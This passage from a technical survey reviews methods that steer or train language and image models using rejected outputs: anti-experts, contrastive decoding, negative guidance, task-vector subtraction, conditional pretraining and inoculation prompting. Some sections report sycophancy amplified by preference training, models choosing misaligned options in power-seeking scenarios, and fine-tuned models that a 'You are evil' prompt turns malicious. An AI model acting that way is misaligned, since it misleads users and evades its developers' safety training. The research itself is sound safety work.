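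The full method reduced toxicity the most, with a moderate loss of fluency and almost no loss of diversity. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This may be partly because they compared single continuations, while the table shows how often at least one of 25 was toxic.

The toxic comments seem to have helped much more than the non-toxic ones, since the expert's text was nearly as toxic as GPT-2's. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the anti-expert's influence was doubled, while the expert simply wrote the text itself.

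In the version without an expert, the base model takes its place, and the formula becomes

$$\text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-\big)$$

This also amplifies the base model's existing preferences. With $\alpha = 2$, the ratio of A to B in the example rises from 5:3 to 125:27, although the anti-expert assigns them equal probability. That may partly explain why diversity fell to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency and diversity to a weaker contrast between the base model and the anti-expert.

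DExperts reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level with about 650 comments in each training set and about three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU. A developer could therefore build an anti-expert for a new kind of unwanted text with little data and compute.

Sentiment was harder to control with rejected text alone. Liu and colleagues trained an expert on positive film reviews and an anti-expert on negative ones, then tried to make GPT-2 write positive text. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated positive. A prompt counted as negative if all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations were negative.

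| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Base model and anti-expert | 60.7% | 4.4% |
| Expert's own text | 79.8% | 43.8% |
| DExperts, all three models | 94.5% | 36.4% |

Steering away from negative text barely worked on negative prompts. Part of the gap between this anti-expert version and the full method comes from their strength settings, which were 2 and 3.2. But the result also fits the pattern seen with penalties in training, where avoidance works best when the model's other likely outputs are acceptable. Most continuations of a harmless prompt are non-toxic, but few of GPT-2's continuations of a negative prompt are positive.

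*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) later applied DExperts to a 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual model in English and five other widely used languages. DExperts lowered the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation by 28%, compared with about 40% in the original English experiment. The new experiment used far fewer comments, with only 3,500 toxic ones in English.

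Goodtriever, which uses the same formula, achieved a 38% reduction. It replaces the expert and anti-expert with collections of non-toxic and toxic text, and calculates token probabilities from the most similar passages. A developer can correct it by adding or deleting examples, without training. DExperts transferred better from one language to another, which is some evidence that a trained anti-expert learns more than the wording of its examples.

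### Subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding uses the same arithmetic, but its second model is a smaller one from the same family, not one trained on rejected text. Li and colleagues call this model the amateur. For instance, they paired OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, with a 125-million-parameter version. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so subtracting their predictions makes these faults less likely. On average, human raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling.

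Contrastive decoding needs no labels or extra training, but the developer can't choose which faults it removes. If a harmful behavior is equally common in both models, the two models' scores for it mostly cancel out, and the behavior stays unchanged. If the larger model has learned a misconception more firmly than the smaller one, subtraction strengthens it. Contrastive decoding can therefore improve general quality, but it is a poor substitute for an anti-expert when people have identified a specific kind of bad output.

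Subtraction can also remove things the amateur gets right. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) used the DExperts formula without an expert, subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur from LLaMA-65B. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at a strength of 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at a strength of 1. A 7-billion-parameter amateur made the model worse. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9%, perhaps because small models also get many common facts right.

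### Whether the subtraction causes the improvement

Researchers have also used contrastive decoding to stop models that handle images and text from describing objects that aren't in the picture. The amateur is usually the same model with a damaged input, such as a noisy copy of the image. The damage is meant to make the amateur rely on guesswork, which the subtraction should then remove.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes nearly all of the improvement under ordinary sampling to the plausibility rule, which makes the model choose its most likely token more often. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether subtraction lowered the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones, using questions to which a model had answered "yes, the object is there".

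For the method that adds noise to the image, a wrong answer ranked above a correct one in 52.3% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Two other methods reached 63.9% and 69.1%, but whether an answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in how far they shifted its score, and one of the two made wrong answers more likely on average. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtracted values with random noise of a similar size, image caption scores stayed the same or improved.

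This is strong evidence against these methods. It is weaker evidence against contrastive decoding for reasoning, where O'Brien and Lewis found that the full method helped when the model took a majority vote over many attempts, but the plausibility rule alone did not. The cutoff also can't explain the DExperts results, because Liu and colleagues applied the same 90% cutoff to GPT-2 and the other baselines. However, they didn't replace the anti-expert with random noise, which would be a useful test of any method that subtracts predictions.

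### Negative models for image generation

Subtraction was already standard in image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it, predicting at each step what part of the current image is noise. Under classifier-free guidance, the program makes two predictions at each step, one with the user's prompt $c$ and one with an empty or negative prompt $c'$. It then combines them:

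$$\epsilon = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - \omega\,\epsilon(x_t, c')$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly finished image and $\omega$ is the guidance strength. The formula has the same form as DExperts without an expert, but both predictions usually come from the same model. Preference training makes that model better at producing images that people like, so it also improves the prediction that guidance is supposed to steer away from.

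*Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model for the negative prediction. The researchers took image pairs that people had already ranked, reversed the rankings and ran ordinary preference training, so the model learned to produce the kind of image people disliked. Despite the shared name, the method differs from the NPO loss in language models, which directly lowers the probability of rejected outputs.

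The negative model can't be too different from the positive one. If their predictions were independent random noise with a variance of 1, the combined prediction would have a variance of

$$(1+\omega)^2 + \omega^2 = 2\omega^2 + 2\omega + 1$$

With $\omega = 5$, that is 61. Wang and colleagues therefore built the negative model from the original parameters $\theta$, part of the change from normal preference training, $\eta$, and part of the change from reversed training, $\delta$:

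$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta + a\eta + b\delta, \qquad a, b \in [0, 1]$$

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5, 0.9 billion parameters) and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL, 3 billion). PickScore and ImageReward are automatic scores from models trained to predict human preferences. They reported two versions for SD 1.5, and the last row shows the one with the higher PickScore.

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
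|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.75 | 0.106 | 22.06 | 0.625 |
| DPO for images | 20.98 | 0.112 | 22.57 | 0.877 |
| Negative model added | 21.26 | 0.203 | 22.32 | 0.683 |
| DPO and negative model | 21.58 | 0.310 | 22.69 | 0.921 |

Adding a negative model helped more than DPO on the smaller model, but less than DPO on the larger one. Using both gave the best scores on both models, so the negative model improved on what DPO achieved alone.

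That contribution may not depend much on knowing what people dislike. *Self-NPO* (2025) uses no human rankings and instead fine-tunes the model on its own partly generated images to make a slightly worse copy. With this copy as the negative model, SDXL's PickScore rose to 22.26 and its ImageReward reached 0.670, close to the 22.25 and 0.683 for Diffusion-NPO in the same test. But on HPSv2.1, another predictor of human preferences, Self-NPO raised the score only from 28.04 to 28.24, while Diffusion-NPO reached 28.98. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from subtracting a weaker model, as in contrastive decoding, and how much the human labels add depends on the measure.

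The closest equivalent to the full DExperts formula is in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* by Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026). They trained one model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, each with the ordinary diffusion loss. At every generation step, the program subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's, multiplies the difference by a strength that the user chooses, and adds the result to the base model's prediction.

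Jiang and colleagues also worked out how this relates to DPO. If the final model is written as the base model plus the positive model minus the negative one, the DPO gradient has a separate term for each trained model, and the terms are connected only by a shared weight. Dividing by that weight leaves two independent imitation losses, which don't need paired data. For diffusion models, Jiang and colleagues report higher preference scores and more varied images than with DPO.

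Combining predictions step by step only approximates the distribution of images that the developer wants. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines that distribution explicitly. Its method generates many images together, trains a small classifier during generation to recognise unwanted ones, and uses it to decide which partly finished images to continue. Adding this step to existing guidance methods improved the trade-off between avoiding unwanted content and keeping image quality, but required more computation.

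### Subtracting parameters

A developer can also subtract a bad model's parameters, which leaves a single ordinary model at the end. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a copy of a model on unwanted behaviour and called the change in its parameters a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

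The edit moves the model's weights in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the distance. The experiment used GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on toxic online comments. It measured toxicity in 1,000 generated texts, and used perplexity on Wikipedia text to check how much of the model's general ability remained.

| Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
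| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over $10^{10}$ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, while subtraction removed most of the toxicity with little damage. Learning from toxic comments worked better than learning from non-toxic ones, but only by about 10 texts out of 1,000. The random change had no effect, so the direction of the edit mattered.

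It is less clear why subtracting a task vector should remove a behaviour. Parameters interact, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that combining task vectors can produce behaviour that a simple linear model would not predict. Subtraction can also remove what the bad behaviour shares with good behaviour. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) addresses this by comparing the toxic task vector with several others and subtracting only the part unique to it. The more vectors it compared, the less the edit harmed other tasks.

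The strength of the subtraction also has to be chosen carefully. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers a negated task from one image model to another. At a strength of 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. Doubling the strength lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by another 12.2 points, but the losses on the controls grew to 4.5 and 6.7 points. At higher strengths, accuracy on all three tasks fell at the same rate, so strengthening the edit further only made the model worse overall.

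### Subtraction in situations outside the tuning data

The most thorough test of whether parameter subtraction carries over to new situations comes from robotics. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove each of the ten skills, such as opening a drawer, of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. After each edit, they tested the model on the targeted skill and on the other nine.

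At a fixed strength, the edit suppressed five skills while leaving the others partly intact. It failed to suppress three others, and in two cases the robot lost all its skills. Wang and colleagues then tuned the strength for the five successful cases and tested them from 20 new starting positions.

| Removed skill | Successes on the removed skill | Success kept on the other nine skills | Success rate on the worst-affected other skill |
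|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Skill 2 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Skill 3 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Skill 5 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Skill 6 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

The suppression carried over fully, but the robot kept only about half of the unedited model's success on the other skills. Removing two skills at once lowered success on the others to 10%, and removing three or more left the robot unable to do anything. Robot control may be especially sensitive because one bad movement can ruin a whole attempt. By contrast, when Ilharco and colleagues made an image classifier worse at eight tasks, one at a time, its average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Parameter subtraction can therefore look more precise than it is when tested on single predictions.

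*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar side effect in language models. Instead of subtracting a task vector, it identifies and removes parameters that support sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The edited models were less sycophantic on new questions, new phrasings and a dataset not used in the edit. They largely kept their general abilities but became less likely to correct an answer when a credible source contradicted it. The two behaviours share some parameters, and a test of sycophancy alone would have missed the harm.

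### Changing the strength after training

In the sentiment experiments, Liu and colleagues tried many values of $\alpha$ on the same trained models. Higher values gave stronger control but less fluent text, and the trade-off was smooth.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, provide a theoretical reason why changing $\alpha$ can stand in for more training. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an anti-expert $\pi^-$ that maximises a score $b$ for how bad a response is. With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the exact solution is

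$$\pi^-(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{b(x,y)/\beta}$$

Putting a negative weight, $-\alpha$, on this model in their formula gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi^-(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{-\alpha} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\alpha b(x,y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is what reinforcement learning would produce if the developer penalised badness and used a KL penalty of strength $\beta/\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore has the same effect as retraining with half the KL penalty. The left-hand side is the DExperts formula without an expert, applied to whole responses.

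The match is only approximate in practice. Applying the formula one token at a time gives a somewhat different distribution over whole responses, and an anti-expert trained to imitate bad text isn't the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem. Hamidieh and colleagues combined models trained on different rewards, mainly using the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and recovered most of the gain from training directly on the combined reward. This result supports the general idea, but it is less direct evidence about subtracting a model of harmful text.

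### Computing costs and the risk of a harmful model

Each method has different running costs.

| Method | Extra work during generation | Extra model to keep |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | One prediction from each added model per token | Expert and anti-expert |
| Contrastive decoding | One prediction from a small model per token | Small ordinary model |
| Diffusion-NPO | None beyond normal guidance | Negative image model |
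| Parameter subtraction | None | None, unless the strength has to change |

The added models can be much smaller than the main one. Liu and colleagues got slightly less toxic text with experts based on the smallest GPT-2 instead of experts the size of the base model, though perplexity rose from 32.41 to 38.20. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their amateur model added 3.25% to the total computation.

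The small model used for subtraction can even save time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, used the same small model for drafting and subtraction. They calculated that generation on maths problems would be about 3.3 times as fast as with the large model alone, assuming each step takes the small model a twentieth as long as the large one. An anti-expert trained on toxic text would probably save less time, because the large model would reject more of its drafts.

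The more serious drawback is that the developer must build a model that is good at producing the unwanted output. Ilharco and colleagues' toxic model wrote toxic text 57% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the original. The added danger is small for rude comments, but an anti-expert that writes hazardous instructions could be more dangerous than the model it is meant to make safer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their method to generate hateful text.

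DExperts requires the developer to store this harmful model securely for as long as the main model is in use, while parameter subtraction lets the developer delete the harmful model after the edit.

DExperts also affects only text generated by the combined system. The base model's parameters haven't changed, so on its own it can still write everything it could before. Parameter subtraction changes the model, but in a brief retraining test on one removed robot skill, Wang and colleagues found signs that the edit had hidden the skill without erasing it.

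## Learning bad text under a label

Using an anti-expert requires at least two models, one of which writes bad text. Control tokens, which mark training text as good or bad, let a single model learn both kinds without a penalty.

### How conditional training works

The best-known version is conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied it to pretraining in four steps:

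1. A program splits each document into segments (sentences of prose or lines of code) and scores each one.
2. It puts a "good" token before every segment that meets a threshold and a "bad" token before every other segment.
3. The model trains on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. At generation, the developer starts the text with the good token and sets the bad token's probability to zero, so the model can't switch to bad text partway through.

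Labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents. Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved general ability.

If the model learns the labels perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the result. With $p$ as the distribution of the training text,

$$\pi(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

In the earlier four-token example, if only D is bad, the good token removes D and keeps A, B and C in their original proportions, so there is no squeezing. PMPO has the same optimum only if its KL term has exactly the right weight.

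Deleting D from the training data would have the same effect. The argument for labels is that the model can still learn grammar, facts and the signs of bad text from examples that a filter would discard. The drawback is that the model can still write D, which it does every time after the bad token and 5% of the time with no label.

### Five objectives compared during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to follow PEP8, a style guide for Python code. Automatic tools, rather than people, supplied all the scores. In the toxicity task, a sentence got the bad token if a classifier put its probability of being toxic above 0.00056, which is a strict threshold.

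| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Predict it after a bad token |
| Filtering | Discard documents with a low average score |
| Unlikelihood | Penalise every token in low-scoring segments |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate it with less weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Imitate it with a weight based on how its score compares with the expected score |

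Ordinary pretraining produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training lowered this to 0.0011. Conditional training was also the only method on the Pareto frontier for all three tasks, meaning that no other method produced less unwanted content without losing more general ability. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, or of a related model for code.

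Filtering removed unwanted content nearly as well, and did better on code style, but it lowered ability more than any other method on personal information and code. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests one reason. It finds that large, sufficiently trained models benefit even from nominally poor text, though it studied low-quality text, not harmful text. The two regression methods reduced unwanted content only slightly and also lowered ability.

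Conditional training slightly improved accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but the code model trained with labels solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one.

### The exception for adversarial prompts

Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues then had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to draw out unwanted text, using successful prompts as examples for new ones. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall, but unlikelihood was by far the most robust on toxicity. The most effective prompt against each model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood.

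That protection came with worse performance on other tasks. The unlikelihood model for toxicity had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, and the one for code solved the fewest programming problems of any method. For personal information, unlikelihood matched the ordinary model's LAMBADA accuracy, but it reduced leaks only slightly and was the least robust method against adversarial prompts.

The strict threshold probably explains some of the damage to the model's predictions. Unlikelihood penalised every token in each low-scoring sentence, and most of those tokens were ordinary words. A model that has become bad at predicting ordinary words may also follow a hostile prompt less closely, so some of the robustness may result from lost ability. None of the methods was safe against a persistent attacker, as scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

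Adding labels late worked less well. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The late versions were trained on fewer labels and had to learn two new tokens, so timing may not be the only reason.

### Toxic training data without labels

Conditional training assumes that a model gains something from reading bad text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this without labels in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They increased the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

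Their hypothesis concerned how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Entanglement is 0 for a concept with its own direction and 1 for a concept that lies along the same line as another. High entanglement makes a concept hard to suppress without disturbing others. In tiny models that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, rare features became less entangled as Li and colleagues added more examples of them.

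They looked for a similar effect in OLMo-1B by training linear classifiers to detect toxic text from the model's internal activations. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the model trained with none. The difference is small, but classifiers could also detect toxicity very accurately from more of the toxic-trained model's attention heads, the components that combine information across a text.

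Li and colleagues then tried to detoxify the models. One method was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
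| 10% toxic data | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean data, DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic data, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Training on toxic data made the untreated model worse but detoxification more effective. The two steered models in the table have similar losses, but the one trained on toxic data did much better on ToxiGen and about equally well on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO result is more relevant to preference training, because toxicity fell on both tests with almost no added downside. With supervised fine-tuning, the benefit on ToxiGen was under two points.

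Adding more toxic data helped only up to a point. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest (26.88) with 15% toxic data and rose to 29.34 with 20%. The best share probably depends on the model and the data.

Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method that labels each post as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it. This method scored 18.99 on ToxiGen and 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower scores are better. The model with 10% toxic data and weak steering did better on both, at 16.25 and 20.09. When that model was given only a prompt asking for respectful text, without steering, it scored 29.07 and 24.84, which is worse than labels on ToxiGen but better on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering therefore accounts for much of the apparent advantage over labels.

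### Harm tags and rewritten text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a different kind of label on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. They inserted copies of a harm tag at random positions in harmful passages, adding up to 5% of each passage's length, and left safe passages untagged. The model learned to predict the tag wherever the text was harmful.

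Their generation method, Safe Beam Search, uses that prediction to avoid bad text. It keeps several partial responses and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then continues with the most likely responses among the rest.

They also had another model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst pages into refusals and moral lessons. The table shows how often the final models complied with harmful requests. Each model had safety training after pretraining and was then fine-tuned on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

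| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated completely safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Training only on safe text made the model slightly easier to misuse. But most of the improvement came from text that discussed harmful subjects acceptably, which is a kind of good example. The label and the search method together account for the fall from 20.0% to 8.4%.

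When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded. They present this as evidence for tagging from the start, but that model had also gone through ordinary pretraining without the rewritten text.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same set-up to test timing more directly. They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then introduced the tags and rewritten text. With ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe, and the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. With Safe Beam Search, introducing the tags and rewritten text from the start worked best. Early tagging also made safe and harmful text easiest to separate inside the model, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues.

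### Adding aligned examples

In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the bad text was discussion of AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They filtered the data for some models. For others, they added synthetic documents about AI behaviour, which made up about 1% of the tokens.

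They tested the models on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the main test but not those in a held-out set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives main-test results after fine-tuning and DPO, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Main test | Held-out test | Main test, after post-training |
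|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with aligned examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Adding aligned examples helped far more than filtering alone, and doing both helped slightly more. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals, so the filtered model also lost examples of AI behaving well. The aligned documents often described an AI considering a harmful action and explained why it chose not to take it, so the model learned about the bad option together with the reason to reject it.

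The model with added misaligned examples started out worst but ended up better than the unfiltered model after post-training, which resembles the result with 4chan data. But misaligned examples can do lasting harm if they are added late. When Tice and colleagues added them only in about the last tenth of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned option 42% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

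The large gains may also be fairly narrow. The documents closely matched the kind of question in the tests, and fictional stories about virtuous AI systems worked much less well. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Bringing labelled behaviour back

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The developer tells the model to misbehave while training it on flawed examples, then removes the instruction before the model is used. The instruction acts as the label. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training led to less of it afterwards.

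Models trained this way can still show the behaviour, however. In another paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved normally by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily produced broad misbehaviour, and even prompts about writing secure code produced some.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights trained only on the bad behaviour. They attach these weights while the model learns its main task, then delete them. The method is close to an anti-expert in reverse, because it adds the bad behaviour during training instead of subtracting it during generation. Far fewer prompts could then bring the behaviour back, and the method worked on hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to write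 when instructed. But across nine experiments, the margins of error were too wide to show how much better it was overall.

### When it is better never to have seen bad text

For toxicity, the evidence favours models that have seen some bad text. Toxic writing consists mostly of ordinary words, so filtering removes the examples that show which combinations are toxic but leaves the model able to produce them.

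Specialised knowledge is different from toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens about a subject such as medicine from pretraining made it easier to train the model to refuse questions on that subject, while removing whole documents made it harder. The suggested reason is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is simpler than recognising toxicity. Training on a weapon recipe under a label would also leave the recipe in the model for someone to extract.

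However, filtering can help image generators even without labels. *No Safe Dose* (2026) finds that filtering unsafe images out of pretraining made models safer with no systematic loss of quality. But even models trained on data with no images flagged as unsafe produced some unsafe ones, apparently by combining elements of safe images.

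## Whether a rejection teaches more than an approval

Most of the methods so far are justified by results on particular tasks. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng argues more generally that rejections are a structurally better signal than preferences, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on learning what people reject. This is a position paper with no new experiments, so the case depends on the argument and on how well published results fit it.

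### The argument for prohibitions

When a labeller chooses the better of two answers, the choice depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they want the answer for. The labeller also weighs accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities, and the right amount of each depends on the others. A beginner needs more detail than an expert, for instance, which changes what counts as concise. A preference label reduces all of this to a single choice. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture what people want.

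Cheng thinks that saying what is wrong with an answer is much simpler than comparing answers. For example, an answer either gets the capital of Germany wrong or it doesn't. On this view, prohibitions are discrete, independent, checkable and stable across contexts. Each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted answers, so after enough of them nearly any answer left should be acceptable. Comparisons offer no such guarantee, because people may prefer A to B in one context and B to A in another.

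Cheng cites Karl Popper in support, who held that one counterexample can refute a universal claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. For example, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", however many white swans people have seen.

Popper's point does apply to the claim that every answer a model gives is safe, since one dangerous answer disproves it. The one-sided verifiers described earlier are based on the same logic. But a model that has to answer a question needs to find one good answer, so the asymmetry is reversed. A single example of a good answer shows that one exists and what it looks like, which no number of bad answers can do.

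A small calculation suggests that a learner usually gets more information from the rarer label. Suppose a question has 1,000 plausible answers, each equally likely to be the only correct one. Learning that a particular answer is wrong provides $\log_2(1000/999)$, or about 0.001 bits of information. Learning that it is correct provides $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. If instead 999 answers are fine and one is dangerous, it is the rejection that provides about 10 bits. Real models also generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the actual gap will be different. Still, the calculation fits the earlier result on logic puzzles, where almost everything the models could write was wrong and they learned nothing from penalties.

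### Silence, exceptions and conflicts

If the rules only prohibit things a model might write, such as false statements, malware and private data, an empty answer complies with all of them, however many there are. Most refusals comply too. A developer can add a rule against leaving a reasonable question unanswered, but that is a demand for helpfulness phrased as a prohibition, and which questions are reasonable depends heavily on context.

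Such rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids stating the lethal dose of a drug and another forbids withholding safety information. If a nurse asks how much of the drug would kill a patient, a model can't obey both.

Prohibitions also need context in practice. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns the mistakes of AI coding agents into written rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do and what it should do instead, and can list exceptions under "Unless". If two rules give different responses to seemingly the same action, the system keeps them separate or narrows their conditions. Even in software, where errors are unusually easy to check, a useful prohibition included an instruction about what to do.

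The claim that any remaining answer will be acceptable also depends on the model. Cheng relies on pretraining to supply good answers, but a developer can't tell by adding more rules whether the answers that remain likely are good.

Cheng also cites KTO as support, arguing that an "undesirable" label carries more information than a "desirable" one. But KTO's inventors recommend giving desirable outputs at least as much total weight as undesirable ones.

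Near the end of the paper, Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. Cheng therefore proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. This is much more modest, and more plausible, than the claim that prohibitions are better in general.

### Whether preferences are to blame for sycophancy

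Cheng criticizes preference training mainly for making models sycophantic. People tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so a model can easily learn agreement from their comparisons. Cheng considers this a structural fault that more preference data cannot fix.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for the first part in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset in terms of 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

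Training can turn a small bias like this into a large one. The mechanism, which Cheng takes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), is a correlation between agreement and reward in the model's outputs before training. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and the reward model gives agreement an extra 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model then agrees 88% of the time.

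However, this calculation is the same whether the labels behind the reward were approvals or rejections. If users press the thumbs-down button when a model corrects them, a model trained only on those rejections will learn to stop correcting people. OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update used both approvals and rejections.

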